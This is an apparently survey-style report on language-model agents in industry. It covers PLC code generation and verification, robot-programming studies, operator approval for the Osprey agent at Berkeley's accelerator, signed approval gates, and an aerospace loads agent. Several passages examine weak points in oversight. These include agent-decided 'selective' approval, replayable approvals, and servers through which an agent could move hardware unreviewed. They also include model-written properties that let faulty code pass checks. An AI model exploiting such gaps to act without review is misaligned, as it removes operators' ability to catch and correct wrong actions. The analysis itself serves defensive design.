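The verifier in *SafeInferCom* (2026) classifies each plan as unsafe, safe but short of the goal, or valid. In that paper's standard tests, "unsafe" mostly means that the robot attempted an action whose preconditions were not met, such as picking up an object while already holding another, so the verdict is little guide to whether a person could get hurt. The method also assumes that the software knows the full state of the world and that every action has its expected effect. Neither assumption held for Köhle and colleagues' faulty conveyor.

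### Harms that remain when the robot stops in time

An agent can undermine a safety function without changing it, simply by raising the robot's speed. At a constant rate of deceleration, doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance, so a stop zone calculated for the old speed would be too small. Software outside the agent's control has to enforce the speed limit used in that calculation.

Some robots work without fences and may touch people, within limits on force and pressure. IBF Solutions notes that the pressure limits matter most for sharp edges on tools and workpieces. If an agent switches to a part with a sharper edge, a contact that was harmless before may cut someone, even though the robot's motion hasn't changed. A person should therefore approve any change of workpiece or gripper, even if it looks routine in the production plan.

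Separation distances also don't protect against every machine hazard. ISO 13855 (ISO, 2024) doesn't cover ejected material, heat, fumes, falling loads or broken machine parts. An agent that sets a cutting speed too high could shatter a tool and throw fragments well past the stop zone.

In ordinary production, the most common concern is damaged parts and wrong products. A robot can keep a safe distance from people and still drill holes in the wrong place. Stopping the robot can also spoil a part, for example by interrupting a weld. The 2025 robot standard requires a separate safety function for a normal stop, which halts the robot without dropping its load. IBF Solutions expects this to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. It would also give a supervisor a less drastic way to interrupt an agent whose work looks wrong.

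Agents can also endanger people through advice. For example, an agent might tell a technician that a press has no power after reading only an out-of-date status variable, and the technician might then open the machine and reach inside. A check on write commands would not catch this error because the agent sent no write command. An interlock on the guard may still prevent an injury, but technicians sometimes have to bypass interlocks during maintenance, and then they rely on the information being correct. Instructions that send a person into a machine need at least as much checking as commands to the machine, and the technician should confirm with a meter or a lockout procedure that the power is off.

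## Agents that write programs for controllers and robots

A language model can write a machine's program in advance, and the controller then runs it without the model. Huang and colleagues' model helped to write a stopping rule this way, and other agents now write whole programs for PLCs and robots.

A PLC repeats a fixed cycle, called a scan, in which it copies the sensor readings into memory, runs the program once, and sends the results to the motors and valves. According to *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a scan usually takes 1 to 100 milliseconds.

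Engineers have more time to check generated code than a live write command. Before the code moves anything, they can compile it, run it in a simulation, prove that it obeys a rule, and read it. But a PLC with a 10-millisecond scan runs its program 8.64 million times a day, and a faulty line acts whenever its conditions arise. An engineer who approves a program therefore accepts everything it will do until somebody replaces it, rather than the single change a write command makes.

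### An assistant with plant data and four levels of access

*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes a chat assistant for programming Mitsubishi controllers. The demonstration machine sorts metal discs. It has magazines of chrome, red and black discs and a station that can put an insert into a disc. A conveyor carries the discs past the sorting stations, where compressed air pushes the chrome and red ones into their boxes. The black discs fall into the last box by themselves.

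A general-purpose model has no information about a particular machine's signal names, so the engineer supplies a list of inputs and outputs, a table of labels, the hardware configuration and existing program fragments. Software splits these documents into passages and indexes them by meaning. When the engineer asks a question, the software retrieves the relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. The function library, the language rules and general background each have their own index, so that searches of one kind of material don't interfere with searches of another.

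These documents don't show where the magazines stand or which way the belt runs, so the researchers also had to explain the layout to the model.

The assistant has four levels of access:

1. **Advice.** The assistant answers in text and calls no tools. Asked whether blue discs are available, it answers no, because the plant data include only three colours.
2. **Code display.** On request, it shows code in the chat. One request was for a red disc, a red one with an insert, a chrome one, a black one with an insert and another chrome one. The code used the plant's own labels, including the fill levels of the black-disc and insert magazines.
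3. **Compilation.** The engineer starts the compiler, which returns any error messages.
4. **Deployment.** The engineer explicitly confirms that the program should go to the PLC, and then starts it.

The arrangement puts the approval step where it matters most, since nothing moves before level 4. In preliminary results, the code compiled and the machine ran the new sequence, but Kersting and Benndorf have not yet measured how often the assistant makes mistakes or how much the plant data help.

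The levels also let an engineer go straight from a successful compilation to the live machine, without a simulation or proof in between. On the disc sorter, the worst likely result is a disc in the wrong box, but a press or a furnace would need another level for one of these checks.

### What the compiler misses

A program that compiles follows the rules of its language but may still do the wrong thing. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested generated programs for both compilation and correct behavior on 301 tasks in Structured Text, a common language for PLCs. They ran each program alongside a hidden reference program and compared all outputs after every scan. Across eight models and four ways of using them, 84% of the programs compiled and 72% behaved correctly.

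The models succeeded less often on tasks with longer reference programs. When they wrote code directly, they succeeded on 87% of tasks whose reference program had at most 20 lines, but on 49% of those with more than 80 lines.

One failure involved a shift register, a row of four bits in which each bit should take its neighbour's old value. GPT-4o's program updated the bits in the wrong order, so each bit took its neighbour's new value instead. The register contained 0000 when it should have contained 0111. A reset cleared the register two scans later, and the outputs were correct again. If such a register had been tracking parts on a conveyor, the record would have been missing three parts.

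Brief errors are easy to miss. Chen and colleagues examined 157 programs that ran but behaved wrongly. Checking the outputs only at every fifth scan missed 34 of them, and checking only the last scan missed 98.

Test software can also differ from the real controller. *Trace2ST* (2026) uses Claude to reconstruct PLC programs from recorded signals and runs them on its own interpreter. When it compared this interpreter with an independent tool, three programs gave different results because one tool converted times to seconds and the other to milliseconds. The language standard leaves the choice of unit to the vendor, so a program that passes on one platform may wait a thousand times too long on another.

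### Proving that a press stays open

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program obeys a rule in every case, whereas testing covers only the cases that somebody tries. The usual method for PLCs is model checking, which *PLCverif* (2022) describes as checking a requirement against every combination of inputs and every possible execution.

Take a fictional press with a guard. The rule is that the press never closes while the guard is open. On a real press, a separate safety function would enforce this too, but the ordinary program should also obey it. Suppose an agent writes these two lines:

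```
IF Start AND GuardClosed THEN Close := TRUE; END_IF;
IF AtBottom THEN Close := FALSE; END_IF;
```

The program looks sensible, because it checks the guard before it closes the press. For the model checker, an engineer states the rule as a property of the variables: at the end of a scan, Close must never be true while GuardClosed is false. With three on/off inputs, there are more than a billion billion possible input sequences over just 20 scans. The checker doesn't run them one by one. It turns the program and the property into a logical formula and searches for values that break the property. If it finds some, it returns them as a counterexample:

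| Scan | Start | GuardClosed | AtBottom | Close at end of scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | false | false | true |

The operator starts the press with the guard closed and then opens the guard while the press is moving. The program never looks at the guard again, so Close stays true. The agent receives this table with its code and can see which case it forgot. It adds a third line:

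```
IF NOT GuardClosed THEN Close := FALSE; END_IF;
```

The checker runs again and finds no counterexample. Dantas and colleagues use k-induction, which proves a property for any number of scans, whereas a bounded check covers only a fixed number. K-induction shows that the property holds for the first *k* scans, and that whenever it has held for *k* scans in a row, it also holds for the next one. For the press, *k* = 1 is enough, because the new line switches Close off whenever the guard is open, regardless of what happened in earlier scans.

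Larger programs can have too many possible states to check, and timers are a common difficulty. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a model checker on 32 generated programs with timers, and the results were inconclusive for all 174 properties.

### Results since 2024

Two systems from 2024, LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC, established the practice of returning compiler and checker results to the model. According to Kersting and Benndorf, LLM4PLC raised the rate of successful programs from 47% to 72%, and Agents4PLC produced verifiable programs for 68% of easy tasks and 42.3% of medium ones.

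SemaPLC, from the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA, accepts a program only when logs confirm that the current version has passed every required check. Any edit cancels all earlier results, because even a small change can break something that worked. The agent gets at most two repairs per check. If the check still fails, the system reports the task as incomplete and an engineer can take over.

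In one test, a refinery program had to set a value of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a transmitter failed. The agent's first version compiled, but when the test software simulated low flow, the program output 2,500 instead of 500. The agent used this mismatch to correct the code, as it would a counterexample, and ran the checks again.

On 117 small tasks, SemaPLC passed an average of 72.6% across seven models, compared with 63.9% for Agents4PLC. With GPT-5.5, SemaPLC passed 82.1%. But a program needed to satisfy only 80% of a task's properties to pass, so it could violate one of five and still pass. That threshold is far too low for a property like the press rule.

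*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, in which generated programs control a simulated plant whose sensors respond to the program's actions. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of easy cases but only 25% of hard ones, where independent jobs share equipment. Of the hard motion-control cases that ran, 65% broke a safety rule. Four systems that combine generation with checking, including versions of Agents4PLC and SemaPLC, did not consistently improve the results.

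Verification also ran out of time on 69 of the 100 programs from the Agents4PLC version, and only 11 had all their properties verified. Those 11 succeeded in 37 of 40 cases without a safety violation, though their tasks may have been easier.

### A proof covers only the stated properties

The corrected press program still has a dangerous flaw. If the Start button is stuck or somebody is leaning on it, the press closes as soon as the guard shuts. The proof is valid, because the guard is closed at that moment, but nobody specified that the press must wait for a new push of the button. A program that never closed the press would also pass, so engineers need to specify what the machine must do as well as what it must not do.

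The property also describes a variable in the program, not the physical machine. A heavy press may keep moving after Close becomes false, and a broken switch can report an open guard as closed.

One of Kim and colleagues' cases shows how a program can pass its checks and still be useless. A gripper had to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and a sensor signal confirmed that the receiver had the piece. The model's program treated the signal as confirmation that the receiver was ready, and waited for it before opening the gripper. The program passed its checks because the model had also generated the properties to be checked, and they contained the same error. In the simulated plant, the signal could come only after the release, so the gripper stayed shut for all 1,600 scans. The checker missed this because it let every input take any value at any time, which allowed the confirmation to arrive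 before the release.

People also write wrong properties. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) describes a stairwell light for which an engineer's first property failed in the second scan because the program kept the light on after the sensor signal ended, as the timer is meant to do.

Dantas and colleagues present a two-motor program as a success for their checker, which found a violation in 118 milliseconds. The program is meant to switch from motor A to motor B. One property forbids both motors from running together, and the other forbids B from running without A, so together they forbid B from running at all. The violation that the researchers call a real safety defect is the state the program is supposed to reach. An agent told to satisfy both properties could succeed only by preventing motor B from ever starting.

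Such mistakes are common enough to distort benchmarks. PLC engineers audited the 117 tasks that Tu and colleagues used and found faults in the answer keys of 43. The engineers corrected wrong constants, contradictions and properties that any program would satisfy.

Having a model write the properties doesn't solve the problem, especially if it can see the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for faulty programs. Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that was well formed and consistent with the requirement. The faulty code satisfied some specifications, more often because it had misled the model than because the specification was too weak. Chen and colleagues had their models write tests before the code and in a separate conversation, which prevents copying, but they point out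 that the same model can misunderstand a requirement the same way twice.

A better safeguard is to have different people write the properties and the program. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this for a system that keeps people out of radiation areas at the GSI particle accelerator in Germany. Engineers at GSI wrote the requirements, one team at CERN wrote the program, and another team at CERN verified it. When the program did not match the requirements, the teams worked out which was wrong. A plant could have an agent write the program while people write the requirements and do the verification.

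### Robot engineers with and without an agent

These tests show little about how engineers work with an agent. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) studied this at AKE Technologies, a company that builds robot systems for manufacturers. Four engineers took part, each with at least seven years' experience of ABB's robot simulator. Their team lead chose realistic tasks for two days, eight weeks apart. Each day, the engineers did three tasks with the agent and three without. The second day had new tasks of the same six types, and the engineers swapped which types they did with the agent. One engineer missed the second day, which left 21 attempts with the agent and 21 without.

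Customer confidentiality ruled out cloud models, so the agent was Claude Code running the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B on a local server. The team lead rated how well each solution worked on a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 meets the company's expectations of an experienced engineer. The table combines the results from both days, and its average ratings are calculated from the individual scores.

| Task | Limit (minutes) | Finished with agent | Finished without | Rating with agent | Rating without |
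|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend an existing program | 60 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Write documentation | 30 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Find eight planted errors | 30 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 4 | – | – |
| Reverse a robot's path | 30 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Write paths between many positions | 45 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Stack batteries | 45 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

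The engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks in time with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. The agent was competitive only in programming the paths between positions, which require a lot of nearly identical code, though its documentation scored slightly better. In the debugging task on the second day, both engineers working without the agent fixed all eight errors, while the one using it fixed none of the six logic errors.

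Part of the trouble was that the engineers asked the agent to make every change, even adding or removing a comma, and it often rewrote large parts of the program in response. Its first answers were often a good start, but as the conversations grew longer it drifted away from correct solutions. The agent could also see only the code, not the simulated robot cell where the engineers check movements by eye.

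For the second day, the researchers gave the agent the programming manual and rules automatically. Violations of the company's programming standards fell from 25 to 16, and five of eight solutions had none, compared with two of ten before. The robots' behaviour hardly improved, with its average rating going from 1.7 to 1.8.

The study is small, and the team lead knew which solutions involved the agent. GPT-OSS 120B is also well behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably have done better. But many companies have the same confidentiality rules and can't use those models. Tu and colleagues report that agents cut PLC development time by an average of 45% in internal projects, a much better result. That figure comes from the tool's developers and isn't based on a controlled comparison, so the AKE study is better evidence, at least for engineers who are new to agents.

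### Who can supervise such an agent

Experience with AI seemed to matter more than experience with robots. The engineer who used AI almost daily finished two tasks with the agent. Two others, who used it weekly or a few times a month, finished one each. The fourth, who had worked at AKE for 13 years but rarely or never used AI, finished none. This is weak evidence, since there were only four engineers and their results differed by at most two tasks, but it is a reason not to assume that a senior robot engineer can supervise an agent without training.

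Experience with AI was not enough either. Three engineers extended a program both with and without the agent. All three finished in time and met expectations when they worked alone, so they clearly knew how to do the job. But they couldn't get the agent to do it in time, and all three got the lowest rating for how well the program worked, including the one who used AI almost every day.

Supervising a programming agent therefore takes skill in steering it and in judging the program it writes. Steering includes knowing when to edit by hand and when to start a new conversation. Fares and Herbold found that a short introduction didn't teach this, and they recommend dedicated training with exercises. Judging the program takes knowledge of the robot and its cell. In Sun and Staron's *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026), an expert at a machinery company said that developers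 need to rewrite the generated code. Someone who can't write the program unaided will struggle to do that.

The two skills don't have to come from the same person. One engineer could direct the agent, and another, who hasn't spent an hour trying to get an answer from it, could test the program in the simulator and decide whether to accept it. The focus days didn't test how well engineers review an agent's finished code, and automation bias could affect the second engineer too.

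Whoever directs the agent also needs to be allowed to abandon it and work by hand. The engineer with the most AI experience spent the full hour using the agent to extend the program without finishing, but completed a similar task by hand eight weeks later in 18 minutes.

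## Operator approval in daily use: the control room of the Advanced Light Source

The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California, is a particle accelerator. Electrons circulate in a ring and give off X-rays, which supply more than 40 experimental stations called beamlines. Although it is not a factory, it is an informative place to study operator approval because a language-model agent there works with live hardware and a very large control system. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of control channels, each a named reading or setting, at more than 230,000. A wrong magnet setting can damage equipment, and any interruption of the beam means losing at least 30 minutes and sometimes several hours.

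The agent, known as the Accelerator Assistant, runs on Osprey, a software framework from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for agents in control rooms.

### From one sentence to an hour of measurements

An operator asked the assistant to run a test on the accelerator's insertion devices, which are magnets with an adjustable gap. The operator wanted to know whether the height of the electron beam depends on the direction in which the gap changes, an effect called hysteresis. The assistant had to look up each device's smallest and largest gap over the past three days, then move the device from its largest gap to its smallest and back while measuring the beam's height.

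The request specified 30 gap settings, with a five-second wait after each one and then five measurements within about a second. A round trip therefore takes about 60 settings and six minutes per device. The whole measurement took about an hour, enough time for up to 600 write commands.

To handle such a request, the framework in *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) first uses a language model to condense the conversation into a short task description. The model then decides separately for each available tool whether the task needs it, and the planner receives only the relevant tools. This keeps the prompt short, but it depends on the model's judgement, so it is a weaker safeguard than the fixed rules that removed tools in Köhle and colleagues' simulated factory.

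Next, the model writes a complete plan before calling any tool. The plan lists every step and the earlier results it uses. The operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps. An agent that chooses its calls one at a time never gives a supervisor a whole plan to review.

For the gap measurement, the assistant worked out the dates, found the right channels, retrieved the archived gap values and wrote three Python programs. The first calculated the range of each gap, the second moved the devices and measured the beam, and the third drew the plots, which showed no significant hysteresis, as the physicists expected. Osprey scans generated code for commands that write to hardware. Code without such commands can run in a read-only mode, but the Advanced Light Source requires an operator's approval for all write access. The programs run in containers, isolated environments with restricted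 access to the rest of the network. Afterwards, the code, results and logs remain available for review.

Approving the plan was not enough to make this scan safe, because the assistant had not yet looked up the gap ranges or written the program that would move the devices. The operator could only approve a scan between two unknown values. Osprey's *Human Approval*, which documents this earlier design, describes a second approval request that shows the operator the finished program and any safety concerns, such as changes to set points.

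### A replaceable agent behind a fixed gate

By May 2026 Osprey's developers had retired their own planning software. Hellert, Martino and colleagues explain in *Status of Osprey* that coding agents change within weeks and a small team at a research facility can't keep up. Osprey now uses Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent from Anthropic, and a facility can switch to another model by changing one setting. The facility still controls the operator's screen, the safety checks, the tools and the connections to the hardware.

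In the status paper, four safeguards apply to each proposed action. Software first scans the code for risky patterns. An operator then approves, changes or rejects the action. Next, software blocks any command that uses a channel not on the permitted list or a value outside that channel's limits. Finally, the command runs in a container, so the agent never has direct access to the accelerator's network.

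Osprey's *Architecture Overview* gives a different order for the checks on a single write. First, a kill switch can block all writes, then software checks the limits, and the operator decides last. This order saves the operator from reviewing commands that the software would refuse. But if the operator can change the value, the software has to check the limits again afterwards, as it does just before the write in the documentation's example.

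In that example, an operator asks the agent to raise the current in a steering magnet by 0.5 amperes. The agent finds the channel, reads the present value of 1.2 and calculates the new one. The operator then sees the question "Write 1.7 A to SR03C:COR:H1:CURRENT?" and approves the change, and the agent reports that the magnet is at 1.7.

The question includes the target but not the magnet's present value, 1.2. If the agent had made the sign error that GPT-5 made in the Erlangen test, the operator would have seen 0.7 instead of 1.7. Both values could be within the limits, and an operator who didn't remember the starting value would have nothing to compare 0.7 with. The software could easily show the present value and the change, +0.5, which would make a reversed sign much easier to spot.

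The settings also allow approval to be less independent than the status paper suggests. A facility chooses for each tool whether approval is always necessary, never necessary or "selective", which leaves Claude to decide whether it is necessary. Osprey's *Python Execution Service* explains that the agent itself asks for confirmation before it runs generated code with write access, and that there is no separate approval interface. If the agent did not ask, the kill switch and the limits would still apply, but a wrong value within the limits could reach the machine. A facility could presumably close this gap by setting the tool that runs programs to "always".

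### A hundredfold saving and some missing numbers

The main published result is that the assistant cut preparation time for the gap measurement by a factor of about a hundred, from several hours to a few minutes. Hellert and colleagues base this comparison on how long such work usually takes and did not time an expert on the same task. The measurement itself still took an hour, so the whole job speeds up by much less than a factor of a hundred. If preparing it by hand takes five hours, the total falls from six hours to slightly more than one.

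The developers also report successes at other facilities, including Fermilab, near Chicago. There the agent found within minutes that an explanation from an old logbook entry did not match the machine's actual configuration, and the accelerator's experts agreed. Seven US accelerator facilities had deployed Osprey by May 2026, and Berkeley Lab later put the number at eight.

None of these accounts reports how often operators reject or change proposals, or approve wrong ones. According to the status paper, every write in the gap measurement passed through the safety checks, so an operator had the chance to stop a bad command but might not have recognised one.

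The facilities may already have some of the missing data. If software checks the limits after the operator approves a command, every command it then refuses is one the operator approved and should probably have questioned. Counting these refusals would give a rough measure of how carefully operators review commands. The count would miss wrong values within the limits, so a facility would also have to compare a sample of approved commands with what the operators had asked for.

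Operators may also get worse at reviewing over time. In January 2026, 100 participants from ten research facilities met in Berkeley to discuss such agents. Their report, *Agentic AI for User Facilities* (Hellert, Abramov and colleagues, 2026), recommends read-only access by default and human approval for writes. It calls the loss of manual skills the most critical structural risk and recommends training and regular drills. Operators need the same skills to review an agent's work, and someone who hasn't written a scan program for years will find it harder to judge one.

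### A beamline with a fixed set of operations

The agent at Beamline 5.3.1 of the same facility has much less freedom. *Orchestrating agentic systems at ALS beamline 5.3.1 with Osprey and Bluesky* (2026) describes an agent that can only combine predefined operations, such as taking a reading, scanning a motor through a range or aligning a sample. All hardware actions go through the Bluesky Queue Server, which the beamline already used for ordinary experiments. The server runs requests one at a time and checks them against the equipment's limits. Users can review a proposed experiment before it starts and stop it at any time.

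In one test, a user asked for measurements of five metals, each of which absorbs X-rays strongly above a characteristic energy. The agent looked up the energies in a reference database and proposed a scan of 61 steps around each one. When a user requests manganese at 25,000 electronvolts, the agent points out that this doesn't match manganese's characteristic energy and proposes a scan around 6,539 electronvolts instead.

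Such a plan is much easier to review than a Python program. It consists of five scans, each with a start, an end and a number of steps, and a scientist can check those numbers without knowing how to program. The disadvantage is that the agent can only perform operations that someone has already defined.

An experienced user took about four minutes to prepare the five scans by hand and about one minute with the agent. In this single comparison, the speedup was much smaller than in the control room, probably because the user also had ready-made operations to work with. A factory whose machines already have well-designed functions should expect a speedup closer to fourfold.

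A queue also improves safety. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the queue server at the Advanced Photon Source, an accelerator near Chicago. The server can run only one operation at a time, so it rejects any write that arrives during an experiment. But it has no control over commands that bypass it, such as when an operator moves a motor from another program.

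One of the tool servers at that facility deliberately has no approval step. Its developers leave approval to the program that runs the agent, because the operator uses that program and because separate approval steps in every server could become inconsistent. Du and colleagues acknowledge that if someone connects an agent program without an approval step, the agent can move hardware without any review. The server could prevent this by requiring proof that a person had accepted the command.

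### Signed approvals for factory machines

Graul, Żarski and Mikołajewski published a design for this kind of approval step in factories in *Applied Sciences* in 2026. Their agent looks up a machine's technical data in its Asset Administration Shell, a standardised digital description, so it is less likely to invent values. The agent can act only through functions that the machine exposes over OPC UA, and the PLC enforces its own safety limits on them. A cryptographic gate blocks every physical action until a person authorises it.

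Such gates often use digital signatures. Each operator has a secret key, perhaps on a smart card, and the gate holds the matching public key. Suppose the agent proposes setting the speed of coating machine 4 to 120, and the operator accepts. The card uses the secret key to calculate a signature from the exact text of the command, and the gate uses the public key to check that the signature matches the command. If anyone changes 120 to 210 after the approval, the check fails and the machine does nothing.

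The signature proves that somebody with access to that operator's key accepted that exact command. After an accident, it shows which command a person approved, in a record that is hard to alter. It also protects operators from blame for commands they never accepted. The gate works even if the agent fails to request approval, as long as the agent has no access to the key.

But the signature can't show that the operator understood the command, or even read it. A colleague may have used a card that the operator left in the reader. The screen may have shown something different from what the card signed. The command itself may also be wrong.

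An approval can also go out of date. If a signed command has no expiry time or serial number, someone could resend it the next day and the gate would accept it. Du and colleagues recommend tying each approval to a specific target, a specific change and the conditions under which it is valid, and checking these again just before execution. An agent that remembers a past approval must not treat it as permission for a later action.

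The steering magnet example shows why the second check matters. Suppose an operator approves raising the current from 1.2 to 1.7, and a colleague changes it to 1.6 before the command runs. Writing 1.7 would raise the current by only 0.1 and override a decision the first operator didn't know about. If the approval included the starting value, the software could detect the change and ask for approval again.

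Graul and colleagues justify the approval step partly with a survey of 117 employees in industry, 47% of whom said that human oversight is irreplaceable. The answers are evidence that many employees want a person to remain in charge, but they can't show how well that person would catch mistakes.

The researchers also timed two laboratory demonstrations. A maintenance task took the system 1.7 seconds on its own and 14.9 seconds with human approval. A scheduling task took it about 15 seconds on its own and 62 with approval. Waiting for the person took up most of the time in both cases, but the whole process was still far quicker than the manual work, which experts estimated at about 8 minutes for maintenance and 25 to 40 for scheduling. Graul and colleagues stress that each timing comes from a single scripted run with one human response, so the timings are only a rough guide.

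### How much one approval should cover

If an operator had to approve each of the 600 possible writes in the gap measurement, and each approval took 13 seconds as in the maintenance task, the approvals alone would take more than two hours. By the three-hundredth request, the operator would probably be approving writes without reading them. Each request would also show only one gap value, so the operator could easily lose track of the sequence as a whole.

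Approving every write makes more sense when writes are rare and each one matters. An operator who changes a steering magnet a few times a day has time to check the channel, the old value and the new value each time. The operator also sees the latest readings before deciding and can stop after any step. Approving every write is the most cautious way to start using a new agent, and it produces a record of which proposals people had to correct.

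An operator who approves a whole plan can judge whether its steps make sense together. For instance, the gap measurement, as requested, leaves every device at its largest gap, which may not be where it started. An operator who reads the whole plan could notice this and add a step to restore the original gaps. An operator who approves each write separately would probably notice only at the end, if at all.

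An operator's approval of a plan can become outdated if circumstances change. The original Osprey could also make a new plan when a step failed, and approval of the old plan should not cover the new one. A plan should therefore state its limits, such as which devices may move and how far, and ordinary software should check every write against them. The agent must ask the operator again before going beyond those limits.

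A third approach is to ask for approval only when an action is risky enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that people can't approve every action an agent takes in long, complex tasks. It recommends matching approval to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility, and requiring less approval as the agent proves reliable. *The CASE Framework* (2026), which covers agents in businesses generally, likewise reserves advance approval for actions with serious consequences, so that people don't start approving everything without thinking.

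The difficulty is deciding what counts as risky. If the agent decides, as in Osprey's "selective" setting, it can mistake a risky action for a safe one and skip the review that would have caught the error. Fixed rules are safer, but ten small speed increases may each fall below the threshold and still add up to a risky change, so the rules also need a limit on the total change, like the one Joo and Kim used.

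Relaxing approval for a reliable agent also takes a lot of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one write in a thousand is wrong, a plant would need about 3,000 writes in a row without an error. Somebody would have to check that those writes were correct, because an operator's approval doesn't prove it. Osprey makes it easy to change the model, and the count should start again whenever the plant does so.

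No published comparison shows which approach lets the fewest errors through. Most factories could sensibly start with one approval for each bounded plan and a separate approval for any step that could injure someone or cannot be undone. The operator in Berkeley would then approve the gap scan once, after seeing the actual range for each device, and software would block any write outside that range.

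## Agents that run design and analysis software: a jet-engine part

The agents in Berkeley moved real hardware, so operators could see how a command affected the beam. Other agents work earlier in a product's life, on calculations such as whether a part is strong enough. A wrong result doesn't move any equipment or set off an alarm. But as *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) points out, once a company adds a result to its approved design data, manufacturing, purchasing, testing and certification all build on it.

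Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026), in *DUCTILE*, tried such an agent at GKN Aerospace in Sweden, which makes jet-engine components and employs Pradas-Gómez.

### New loads for an existing part

The part is a turbine rear structure, which sits behind the engine's low-pressure turbine and carries forces between adjacent components. The engine's manufacturer models the whole engine and sends GKN the forces and moments at the seven points where the part meets other components. GKN's engineers apply these loads to a finite element model, which divides the part into small pieces and calculates the stress in each.

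In the trial, a neighbouring component had changed, so the manufacturer sent new loads for 100 load cases. The part, its model and the method stayed the same. The engineers only had to turn this data into input files for the finite element software and compare the new loads with the old ones.

Companies often write scripts for this kind of work, but a script stops working or gives wrong results when the next delivery differs slightly. They can keep adding rules, though eventually hardly anyone understands the script, or they can ask an experienced engineer to adapt it each time. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues wanted an agent to handle these changes.

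### The agent interprets and the tools calculate

The agent, Claude Code running the model Opus 4.6, reads the task description and the company's design practice, a document that sets out the required steps. It then inspects the input files, works out what to do and writes a script that calls a certified loads tool. The tool converts units, selects the critical load cases and writes the files. For each direction at each point, it keeps the case with the highest load, and also the case with the lowest load if that load is negative. This reduced the 100 cases to six.

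The language model does no arithmetic. Engineers can validate the loads tool once and rely on it no matter which language model writes the script. The agent provides flexibility that a fixed script lacks.

The agent can still misread what it should calculate. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), a test of an agent that builds factory simulations, reports that the remaining silent errors came from misreading the specification, not from operating the tool.

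The division was also less clean in practice. The loads tool had no function for renaming points, so the agent's script did that, and it seems to have applied a correction factor to the forces as well. This new code changes the loads directly, so somebody has to review it every time. In one session the whole script was 85 lines long. GKN could shorten the review by adding tested renaming and scaling functions to the loads tool. The engineer would then only have to check the names and the factor.

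Pradas-Gómez and colleagues set twelve requirements for such a system, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Inspection | Engineers can read every prompt, plan and tool call. Each result links to the step that produced it. Logs hold enough detail to diagnose failures. |
| Reproducibility | The company fixes and records the versions of the model, prompt and tools. Verified tools do the engineering calculations. Repeated runs on test cases demonstrate reliability. |
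| Oversight | Engineers review plans and sign off results. Data handling follows confidentiality and export rules. |
| Change control | The agent copes with routine variation without changes to certified tools. Tools connect through simple code that engineers can read and run. Written procedures are clear enough to follow. Any change triggers new tests. |

### Four changes in the delivery

The new delivery differed from the previous one in four ways. The table shows how Pradas-Gómez and colleagues expected each change to affect a traditional script.

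| Change | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The file is in YAML format instead of JSON | The script needs a new file reader |
| The loads are in imperial units instead of SI | Silent error |
| Attachment points have the labels "left" and "right" instead of "port" and "starboard" | The finite element run fails later |
| All forces in the x direction need a correction factor of 1.04 | Silent error |

An error in the file format or the labels would waste time, but an engineer would notice it when the software stopped. With the wrong units or without the factor, the software would finish normally and produce wrong loads.

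The delivery gave forces in thousands of pounds. A thousand pounds of force is about 4,448 newtons, so a script that read the numbers as newtons would make every force about 4,448 times too small. A comparison with the old loads would then show no increase. That might seem reassuring, though an experienced engineer would probably recognise that the forces were far too low.

The missing factor would be much harder to spot. The manufacturer had understated all the x-forces and, instead of sending a corrected file, told GKN to multiply them by 1.04. Without the factor, these forces would be 3.8% too low. Because the factor scales every x-force equally, the tool would select the same six critical cases with or without it. The software would still warn that the new loads exceeded the old ones. Some x-forces had risen by about 15%, but without the factor the report would have put the rise at about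 11%, which is just as plausible.

The agent can also cause a silent error by swapping labels when it translates them. If it swapped left and right, every name would still be valid and the model would run, but each side would carry the other side's load.

The agent had some help with these changes. The three-page task description mentioned the file format and the 1.04 factor, so the agent had to discover only the units and labels for itself. It also had the files from the previous analysis. A correction that reached GKN by email would have been a harder test.

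### Two engineers, two ways of supervising

Two GKN engineers did the task with the agent. The first, who was used to such agents, spent ten minutes reading the documents, then gave the agent the task description and asked for a plan. The plan covered all four changes and listed the processing steps in order. The engineer approved it with a single "yes". The agent wrote and ran the script, and the engineer spent six minutes reviewing the script and the output files. The agent worked for about four and a half minutes in total.

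The second engineer had not worked with such agents and asked the agent for one step at a time: converting the file, reading it with the loads tool, changing the units and renaming the points. The engineer ran the scripts eight times and looked at the results before moving on. At one point the agent used a renaming function that the loads tool doesn't have. It offered to check, found its mistake by reading the documentation and rewrote the code.

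Towards the end, a researcher reminded the engineer that the agent could consult the design practice. The agent compared its work with the document and found three differences. It had included loads at a bearing that the procedure leaves out, used the wrong name for one point, and skipped the comparison with the old loads. It fixed all three. The engineer asked for one last check, and the agent replied that the work covered all the processing steps.

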